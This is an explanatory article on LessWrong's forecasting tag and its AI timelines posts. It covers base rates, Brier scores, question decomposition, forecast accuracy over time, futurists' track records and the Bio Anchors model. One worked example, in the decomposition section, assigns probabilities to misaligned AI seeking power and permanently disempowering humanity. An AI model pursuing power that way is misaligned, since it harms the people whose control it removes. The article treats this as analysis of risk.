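# LessWrong's Forecasting and Prediction tag and its AI timelines collection

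## What is the Forecasting and Prediction tag, and what does its page teach?

LessWrong is an online discussion forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Its users write about how to think well and, increasingly, about AI. They label posts with tags, and each tag has a wiki page that users can edit, with a list of the tagged posts below the text. Users also vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Karma shows roughly which posts people read and liked, but karma figures need a date because the scores keep changing.

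### The definition and its borders

LessWrong's *Forecasting & Prediction* page defines forecasting as making statements about the future, or in some cases the past, and then scoring them. A remark that a recession is coming is a prediction in the everyday sense, but it counts here only once it is precise enough to score and someone scores it. Near the top, the page quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", in which he tells readers to ask what to anticipate, not what to believe. The page also describes forecasting as a test of decision making, not itself a tool for making good decisions.

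*Suggested forecasting wiki text addition* (Nathan Young, 2022) proposed copying the page's text, including this definition, to the wiki of the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement. Zach Stein-Perlman replied there that the definition leaves out questions such as what the world will be like in 100 years. People do think usefully about such questions, even though nobody writing now will be alive to score the answers.

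LessWrong has separate tags for specific predictions, betting and AI timelines. Posts that consist only of actual predictions belong under *Forecasts (Specific Predictions)*, and discussion of method belongs under Forecasting & Prediction. The Forecasts page links to the Betting tag, which covers wagers, as did an older version of the Forecasting & Prediction definition. LessWrong's editors define the AI Timelines tag as discussion of how long until AI reaches various milestones, such as human-level ability, beating a given benchmark or simulating the intelligence of a mouse. They distinguish this from takeoff speed, which is how AI progress runs once human-level AI exists. A post on how to estimate when human-level AI will arrive can sensibly carry both the AI Timelines and the Forecasting & Prediction tags.

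The Forecasting & Prediction tag is for methods, but its post with the most karma is a specific forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" from August 2021, which had 637 points on 18 September 2026. Including it follows the letter of the tag's rule, which excludes only posts made up entirely of forecasts. The post was also under the Forecasts tag, where it showed 567 points in May 2025.

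Part of the reason is that users tag posts one at a time, and authors can tag their own work. The LessWrong activity log for spring 2025 shows that the user Galileo added the forecasting tag to their own essay on the hard problem of consciousness. The list also includes an Indonesian spam post about a blocked mobile banking account, which has one point of karma.

### Who wrote the page

Young wrote in December 2022 that "a friend and I" had added the text to LessWrong's wiki. The edit log shows that a few people later revised it. Young added 2,471 characters in one edit and 1,062 in a later one. Between those two edits, the pseudonymous user niplav added 1,115 characters and cut 2,169, and Yoav Ravid changed about thirty. The last edit, by gustaf on 2 April 2025, added 41 characters.

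For a while, the page also had a list of "updates for the community". Its editors meant these to be points of consensus but admitted that the wiki had no process for checking whether people agreed. According to one entry, the community may overrate forecasting, LessWrong displays few forecasts, and many of its top users have no clear track record. That entry is now gone, but two complaints about the use of forecasts in policy remain.

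The AI Timelines page has two paragraphs. The first defines AI timelines and the second distinguishes them from takeoff speed. Nobody has changed either since July 2020. The page gives no timeline estimate and no method for making one, so readers have to go to the forecasting page or the posts for a method.

### Base rates, calibration and premortems

A forecaster's usual starting point is a base rate: how often an event has happened in a chosen class of similar cases. The example on the page, which comes from a post by Jacob Steinhardt, is the chance that Joe Biden would be US president on 1 November 2024, as seen from late 2021. Young gives three answers:

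- Of 58 presidential terms, 49 ran their full length, which gives about 84%.
- Biden had already served 288 days. Leaving out the five presidents who left office sooner than that, 49 of 53 terms ran to the end, or about 92%.
- Biden was 78. Actuarial tables put the death rate at that age at about 5.1% a year, so the chance of surviving the term was about 85%.

Each answer is an "outside view", a forecast from similar past cases, which the forecaster then adjusts using details of the case at hand. Similar cases can be grouped into many classes, and each class implies its own rate. The editors call this the reference class problem and give no rule for choosing a class. Biden was still in office on the day, which favors 92% over 84%, but it would favor a forecast of 100% even more, so the outcome doesn't settle which class was the right choice.

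Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. The editors state that most people are overconfident and recommend training by answering factual questions, putting a probability on each answer, and comparing those probabilities with how often the answers are right. Decent evidence supports the claim of overconfidence, at least among beginners. Charles Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analyzed 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their forecasts. When the users who had made the fewest predictions gave events an 80–90% chance, the events happened only 50–60% of the time. By contrast, Dillon found that the combined forecast of all users on Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasts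 without trading, was underconfident.

In a premortem, a forecaster who has settled on a number imagines that the forecast turned out wrong and works backwards to what could have caused it. This is the same as asking "how might I be wrong?", but the editors argue that starting from an assumed failure reduces bias toward a conclusion one already likes. They cite no test of whether premortems improve scores.

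### Question decomposition

The page's longest worked example illustrates decomposition, or splitting a question into parts, estimating each, and combining the results. The question is whether misaligned AI (AI that acts on aims its designers did not intend) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The probabilities come from the forecaster Eli Lifland. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so a forecaster can multiply them.

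| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that plans and has strategic awareness is possible by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to use it | 85% | 68% |
| Aligning it is difficult | 75% | 51% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do trillions of dollars of damage | 90% | 46% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 80% | 37% |
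| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

The editors at LessWrong give two reasons for working this way. The first is that a critic can see which of the six numbers to dispute, and the table shows this without any experiment. The second is accuracy, on the theory that each estimate is noisy and combining many of them cancels the noise.

That theory fits averages better than products. Averaging independent estimates of the same quantity cancels noise, but multiplying estimates compounds their errors. If each of six factors is off by an independent 10% of its value, the product is typically off by about 24%. The error is larger when all the estimates are biased in the same direction. Raising each of Lifland's numbers by five percentage points gives an answer of 49%, and lowering each by five gives 24%. Decomposition could still be more accurate than a single overall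 guess if people judge the parts much better than the whole, but that needs to be measured.

Few studies have compared forecasts made by breaking a question into parts with those of a control group judging the question whole, according to *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a short literature review by niplav (2023) under the same tag. niplav takes this finding from a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues. The successes they list mostly concern time series. In one, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal swing and the random part separately. In another, they did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one by one. Lawrence and colleagues also relay a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people out.

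None of this closely resembles multiplying six probabilities about AI. niplav also points to arguments by Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern that decomposition reliably gives probabilities that are too low. No factor can exceed 100%, so each added step either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, and even ten steps at 95% each multiply to only about 60%.

niplav proposed a small experiment: four forecasters, 20 minutes a question, 70 forecasts in all, with chance deciding whether each forecaster decomposes or not. It would take under six hours. Commenters raised a difficulty with any such test, which is that asking people to decompose also makes them think harder, so a gain might come from effort alone. Another commenter defended the method from sports betting, where the chance of winning a tournament is naturally a chain of chances of winning each match. The version on the EA Forum bears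 the title *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, and that is the more accurate description. The evidence does not count against the technique. There is just not enough of it to support the page's claim about accuracy.

### The Brier score, and what ".25" means

The page's "Forecasting Research" section has a warning that forecasts beyond three years are "not good" and that "Anything above .25 is worse than random". The only reference is "Dillon 2020", and the page doesn't explain what the .25 measures.

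A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Somebody who believes 90% and says so expects to score 0.09 on average, while the same person claiming certainty expects 0.10.

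A person who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that. They may still have done better than random, because, as Dillon notes, somebody who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 100% averages 0.33. The warning also makes sense only for averages. A single forecast scores above 0.25 whenever it leans the wrong way, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will score 0.49 three times in ten.

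A score of 0.25 is also fairly easy to beat. Among the less active PredictionBook users in Dillon's data, 41% of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 41% for every question would have scored 0.242 without any knowledge of the individual questions. How good a score is depends on the questions. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 points on mostly geopolitical questions, while prediction markets on sports beat it by 0.04.

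### Do forecasts fail after three years?

The page's "Dillon 2020" is most likely the PredictionBook analysis, which dates from May 2021. If so, it is an odd source for the claim. Dillon sorted the predictions by the time left until the outcome and got these averages:

| Time until outcome | Predictions | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
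| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

None of these scores is close to 0.25, and they improve as the forecasts look further ahead. This is probably because people ask easier questions about the far future, many of them about striking events that are unlikely to happen. Dillon did not conclude that the far future is easier to predict. On Metaculus, where Dillon had 798 resolved yes-or-no questions, the score worsened slightly with range, from 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.169 for the longest-range ones.

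Dillon found that predicted events happened less often than forecasters expected on both sites, and that the gap was larger for events further in the future. Dillon fitted a rough correction to half of the PredictionBook data from the more active users. It turns an 80% forecast into about 74% when the outcome is less than a year off, and into about 58% when it is more than five years off. Dillon advises caution with the formula, since it did not calibrate the other half of the data especially well.

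The difference between easy questions and good foresight is the subject of niplav (2022), in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*. niplav used about 44,000 PredictionBook forecasts and about 48,000 data points from Metaculus, the latter being snapshots of the crowd's combined forecast and not individual predictions. The ranges ran from a day to about ten years. niplav made three comparisons:

- **All forecasts together.** Range and Brier score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 on Metaculus (slightly worse with distance) and −0.02 on PredictionBook (slightly better).
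- **One question against another.** Long-running questions got slightly better scores on PredictionBook, at a correlation of −0.05. On Metaculus the figure was indistinguishable from zero.
- **Forecasts on the same question.** Those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites, though for PredictionBook niplav had to drop questions with fewer than ten forecasts to get a sensible result.

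Only the comparison within questions holds difficulty constant, and it supports the common-sense view that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. It does not show the "horizon" at which they become no better than a constant 50%. niplav tried to estimate that horizon by fitting curves that rise toward 0.25. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another gave 75 days for one site and about a day for the other. Averaged over single questions, the first type gave more than 10²⁰ years. The 3.6 years is the closest result in either analysis to the page's three-year limit, but it comes from a curve that assumes decline, fitted to data that stop short of four years. niplav warns readers not to put much trust in these numbers.

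niplav later reran the analysis on fuller, private Metaculus data and found that most results held, with a horizon of about two years. Before doing so, niplav recorded forecasts of which findings would survive, and by niplav's own scoring a random guesser would have done better.

Neither analysis, then, supports a cutoff at three years, and neither provides much evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. When *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* appeared on the EA Forum, Metaculus had only eight questions with scorable forecasts from five years before the outcome. Older predictions are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

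### Practice, and what is out of date

The editors' final advice is to make many predictions and review them, because ability "can and should improve". Dillon also checked this, and found that PredictionBook users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, so their scores did not improve. Other users did worse on the later questions than on the earlier ones, which suggests that the questions had become harder and that the regulars' skill had improved somewhat. Dillon was unsure how much weight to give this. Frequent forecasters do score better than people who forecast once, but this may be because good forecasters are more likely to continue.

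The page's guide to forecasting organizations has aged more visibly than the techniques it teaches. It still describes Metaculus as focusing on geopolitics, the coronavirus pandemic and topics of interest to effective altruists, but the posts listed under the tag include a series of Metaculus reports on tournaments between AI systems and professional human forecasters, the latest from September 2026. The guide describes Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, as a place to hedge against geopolitical events, but by 2025 Kalshi was in court with several US states over its sports contracts.

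## What do the tag's most-read posts say about how to forecast?

This section uses karma as a proxy for readership because the tag's list gives no page views. The ten posts with the most karma on 18 September 2026 include Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), about a piece of forecasters' jargon, and *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by the user Jotto999.

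| Post | Date | Karma | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 2026 looks like | Aug 2021 | 637 | Specific forecast |
| Will Jesus Christ return in an election year? | Mar 2025 | 427 | Market puzzle |
| Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It | Apr 2026 | 412 | Criticism |
| Taboo "Outside View" | Jun 2021 | 372 | Method |
| Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit | Mar 2025 | 363 | Opinion on AI |
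| Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records | May 2022 | 339 | Criticism |
| The Parable of the King and the Random Process | Mar 2023 | 318 | Fiction about method |
| Murder plots are infohazards | Feb 2025 | 306 | Off topic |
| Scale Was All We Needed, At First | Feb 2024 | 299 | Fiction |
| The Base Rate Times | Jun 2023 | 269 | Forecast-based news site |

Only two of the ten posts are mainly about how to make a forecast, and one of those is a story. Posts that test forecasting against data score far lower on LessWrong. niplav's analysis of range and accuracy had 49 points, Dillon's had 25, and niplav's review of question decomposition had 22. Their combined score is less than a third of the Parable's. The first takes about 41 minutes to read, which may put some readers off, but the decomposition review takes five.

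### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo traces "outside view" back to the meaning it has on the tag's wiki page, a forecast from similar past cases. Two years earlier he had summarized the research behind *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about unusually accurate forecasters, and had urged people to use the outside view far more. By 2021 he thought the term did more harm than good, because people were using it for many other things:

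- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias
- deferring to a survey, a market or conventional wisdom
- doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction
- having a feeling that such events are rare

The term "inside view" had broadened in the same way, to cover causal models, subject expertise and trust in a few respected people. Kokotajlo had heard people describe researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines as both an inside view and an outside view.

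Kokotajlo's main complaint is that saying "on the outside view, this is unlikely" makes a claim seem backed by the research supporting reference classes, even when the speaker hasn't used one. When he asked people who said this what they meant, some had a dataset and others just found the idea weird. Similarly, somebody who suspects that people around them expect AI too soon might add some years to their own estimate "on the outside view". They choose the number of years by intuition alone, and may have ignored biases that push the other way. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class at all.

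He recommends permanently dropping both terms and naming the method instead, with phrases such as "I'm deferring to the markets on this one" or "that was just a wild guess". He would call a comparison with one or two loosely similar cases an analogy. He doesn't object to the methods themselves, and thinks that even suspicion of weird ideas is sometimes appropriate.

One reader later wrote a negative review. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to avoid it temporarily in order to work out what you meant by it, and the reviewer objected to turning that exercise into a permanent ban, noting that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too. The reviewer suggested that speakers consider a more specific term and that listeners ask which meaning the speaker intends. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another reader kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns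 and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either is better.

The 20% is a guess from memory, and nobody in this exchange had counted. Kokotajlo suggested a poll on whether people had overdone the taboo. The milder rule seems to address most of his complaint, because a listener who asks "which reference class?" soon learns whether there is one.

### When the model may be wrong

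Forecasters can trust a method too much even when they name it correctly. In his 2010 post "Confidence levels inside and outside an argument", which had 245 points in September 2026, Scott Alexander separates the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should hold after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

Suppose a model gives an event a one-in-a-billion chance. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the event is 10% likely in that case. The overall probability is:

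(0.99 × 0.000000001) + (0.01 × 0.10) ≈ 0.001

That is about 0.1%, a million times the model's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would hardly change if the model's figure were one in a trillion.

Alexander gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 99.9999999%. He would be much less sure, because political scientists can build models that bear no relation to reality, programmers can leave bugs in them, and website staff can attach the numbers to the wrong candidates. Each of these errors happens more often than once in a billion times.

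Alexander argues that doubt about a model pulls a forecast toward what the forecaster would have believed without it, because they would go back to that belief if they learned the model was worthless. For a two-way race, he puts this starting point at 50%. This is his reply to the objection that a faulty model is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors should cancel. A lottery with a billion players needs no such correction, because one in a billion is already the starting point for each player.

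He also found the mistake among LessWrong's own users. Some had put the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world as low as 1 in 10²⁵. They argued that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions without harm. But black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while those made in the collider might not. Physicists answered this objection with a more complicated argument about white dwarf stars, so the users' conclusion was right, but their own argument didn't justify nearly so much confidence.

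The 1% and the 10% are hard to choose because they can't come from the model, and the answer is roughly their product. A forecaster who instead puts the chance of a faulty model at 0.1% gets 0.01%. One commenter also feared that readers would treat every small probability as arrogant. Other users had once pressed this commenter to abandon a 0.1% estimate about a murder case, but the commenter still thought the estimate was right after studying the case in detail. Alexander's calculation doesn't settle such cases, but it does show that a forecaster who wants to go below 0.1% needs good evidence that arguments of that kind almost never fail.

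"The Parable of the King and the Random Process", by the user moridinamael, shows how blending two possibilities into a single estimate can cause trouble for somebody who has to act on it. A monarch needs to know when the rains will come in order to time the planting. One adviser expects them soon and the other much later, so the monarch decides to plant at a date in between. That date is too late if the first adviser is right, and if the second is right, a drought is coming and the kingdom should be buying food. The monarch could prepare for both outcomes with a forecast of "a 50% chance of early rain and a 50% chance of drought", but the average date leaves out that information.

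### Who has a track record?

Jotto999 sets four conditions for claiming credit as a forecaster. The forecasts must be recorded beforehand, clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Jotto999 accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, of claiming credit without meeting these conditions.

In April and May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus twice moved their expected date for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level breadth) several years earlier. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and implied that he had reached the same view years before. He also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate over whether AI would suddenly outpace everything else. Jotto999 compares him to a pundit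 who always says a recession is coming and takes credit whenever the market falls.

Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming dates because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that timelines would harm other people's mental health. Jotto999 answers that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Good calibration on three-year questions may not carry over to thirty-year ones, but a forecaster who has shown it deserves more trust than one who hasn't. Jotto999 does credit Yudkowsky with making bets about AI with the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

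The post drew 112 comments. Kokotajlo objected that none of the quotations contained a claim to a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought someone could reasonably believe that Metaculus is wrong about AGI without claiming a better record overall. He himself believed Metaculus was wrong about AGI, but he agreed that outsiders could sensibly defer to it over him or Yudkowsky.

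Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and it moved within a month. Eli Tyre answered that if it hadn't moved, everyone would have forgotten the tweet. The user artifex added that a five-year shift within three years was likely anyway. Artifex later reported that in July 2022 the forecast was June 2036, that by September it was July 2043, and that it was afterwards March 2038. The forecast had moved in both directions, so the direction was less predictable than Yudkowsky had suggested.

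Christiano's comment, the highest-rated in the thread, shows how hard it is to score an old debate. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson on how fast AI would progress. But Yudkowsky had also argued that a small group might take over the world with AI, and by 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars. The small-group prediction became easier to judge only after commenters cited headcounts. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied to Christiano that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released its language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later, Zack M. Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

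Elizabeth van Nostrand gave the most general defense of unscored judgment, in points that Rob Bensinger posted and endorsed. She argued that precise forecasting works for only a small share of problems, often not the most important ones, and that people can have valuable models without being good at precise forecasting. But she also said that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people get credit they don't deserve for vague predictions.

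Jotto999 was right that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasting record for readers to judge him by. niplav looked for his record and found two lost bets, no wins, and a Metaculus profile with no resolved predictions. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about AGI. In a later review of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the user Davidmanheim agreed with the argument but thought it dwelt too much on one man, since few people in the community have a significant record.

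### Grading the futurists

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published many dated predictions, including in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded his own predictions and counted 102 of 108 correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the book's 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the site Youtopia, graded them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong published a similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

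| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

For the second exercise, Armstrong split Kurzweil's text into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who signed up to grade them, 34 sent back a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of those people graded every statement. About half of the grades were a flat "false". The graders were unanimous on five statements, which they all rated false and which were mostly about virtual reality or simulated touch. Kurzweil did best with the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by the prediction that privacy would remain a major political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption.

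These percentages need some care because Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as a success. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistaken idea about virtual reality produced several failures. Timing matters too, since Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings and teaching would be remote was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. One commenter gave a 25% chance that Kurzweil is basically right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case most of the 2019 list should be true by 2039.

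Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judged other futurists more favorably in "The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine" (2022). He used a consultancy's grading of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did fairly well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky saw no strong reason in these results to dismiss long-range forecasting. The same year, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and judged that all of them had poor records. His review has its own post under the tag.

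Part of the disagreement is over what counts as good forecasting. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" in 2013 because even 30% accuracy beats chance when the predictions are specific. Commenters asked what the chance rate was, and Armstrong had no decent way to calculate it. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for these predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. One commenter proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then waiting ten years to see who did better. Another remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of the book in high school, and offered to look for the copy. A third pointed out that such a test would flatter the non-experts, because much of the work is in thinking of the prediction.

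## What do the AI timelines posts argue, and how have their forecasts fared?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of when advanced AI will arrive. It gives a probability for every year and lets readers change its inputs, unlike Kurzweil's predictions. Many of the posts on LessWrong's *AI Timelines* page defend, criticize or adjust the model.

### From the brain's computation to a date

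Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, compares the computation that training such an AI would need with the computation that developers can afford:

1. Estimate how big a neural network would have to be to match the computation of a human brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would take to train a network of that size. Size and examples together give the total computation for training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.
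3. Project how much computation a developer will be able to buy each year, and how far better algorithms will cut the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much more computation a transformative system would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, called "anchors". Some anchors start from the brain and differ in how long the AI's practice tasks last, since learning from tasks that last months takes far more computation than learning from tasks that last seconds. The highest anchor counts the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra reserved 10% of the weight in case every anchor was much too low.

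Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put the median at 2052, with 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. When Cotra (2020) posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were unsettled and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. One admiring reviewer compared the framework to a climate model, and other methods to extending a line on a temperature chart. The reviewer liked that people could disagree within the framework. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computation can raise the requirement and keep the rest.

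By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her threshold for "transformative" because an AI that automates AI research could soon produce one that automates the rest of science. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such an AI. When Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, a commenter asked for the word "median" in the title so that readers wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

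### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with past forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil, whose lines he made up. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

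Yudkowsky explains that the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past and thought the results were absurd. It implied that researchers using methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with only about twice the computation. It also implied that 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

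He also brought up Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median was 2050.

Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had not assumed that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. They argued that by the time a brute-force route becomes affordable, somebody has probably taken it or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive. They were also unimpressed by Platt's law. Yudkowsky himself seemed to expect AI between 2025 and 2040, which would make a 1988 forecast of about 2010 rather good for its time.

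### The input that was wrong

Scott Alexander returned to the argument in early 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from more computation and would be smooth enough to measure. She also came close on spending and chip prices. Her large mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

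Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tests than on the broad abilities it would need. Even halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only about 68% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that image recognition test.

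Effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the expected 3.6-fold. According to Alexander, it has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

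Alexander calls the 2050s median no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with what forecasters now believe, because the outcome is not yet known. The evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress, one of the forecast's inputs, is firmer because people have measured it. This evidence also makes Yudkowsky's essay look better than its main prediction does. He expected a change of approach that, in Alexander's judgment, had not come by 2026. But his examples from Go and GPT-2 targeted the assumption that failed, and he was right that it pushed the date too late. Developers now widely use mixture-of-experts, which trains a network in specialized pieces and which he gave as an example of a technique that might cut costs, though he doubted it would lead anywhere.

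The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist had noted in passing that the algorithm estimate rested on one paper, and that Cotra had spent the least time on it. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety group Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for such inputs. Alexander had warned in 2010 against trusting a model's own probability in this way. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure at Open Philanthropy had pushed the estimates later, but admitted the claim is hard to disprove.

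### Three forecasters and three medians

In November 2023, in the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra debated Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI about when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time. The question covers only what AI is able to do, and employers might take longer to make the change.

| Forecaster | Median in November 2023 | Implied year | View in early 2025 |
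|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | Still 2027, for AGI |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | Substantially earlier |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | About 2055 |

Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their forecasts on computation, but they differed partly over what would happen once AI companies could no longer grow simply by spending more on available chips and had to wait for new factories. Kokotajlo thought the milestone would probably come before then. Cotra gave it about a 25% chance of arriving within three or four years. She had expected the useful products of 2023 to appear in 2021, and took the delay as a sign that getting things to work takes a long time.

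They also disagreed about how to allow for delay. Cotra and Erdil would extend a forecast in proportion to its length. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to expect a measured trend to slow. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, then two years away, so he doubled that to four years but saw no reason to add another fifteen.

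Erdil put a 50% chance on the computation models capturing most of what matters. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to the milestone and expected a long wait. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, and not 3 or 300. Erdil said his numbers were mostly the odds he would intuitively accept. Allowing for a wrong model is sensible, but it makes his date depend on what he believed without a model.

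Erdil's description of a typical future is easier to check. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in five years. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, in less than two years. He expected individual AI companies to earn perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years. In December 2026, three years after the dialogue, Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. By early 2025, Erdil had taken only ten years off his forecast, because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks was improving about as fast as he had expected.

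Cotra underestimated AI progress in some areas and overestimated it in others. She had helped fund tests made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it looked set to do so in 1 to 1.5 years. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping before AI could handle hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. She wrote that if the assistants had arrived too, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

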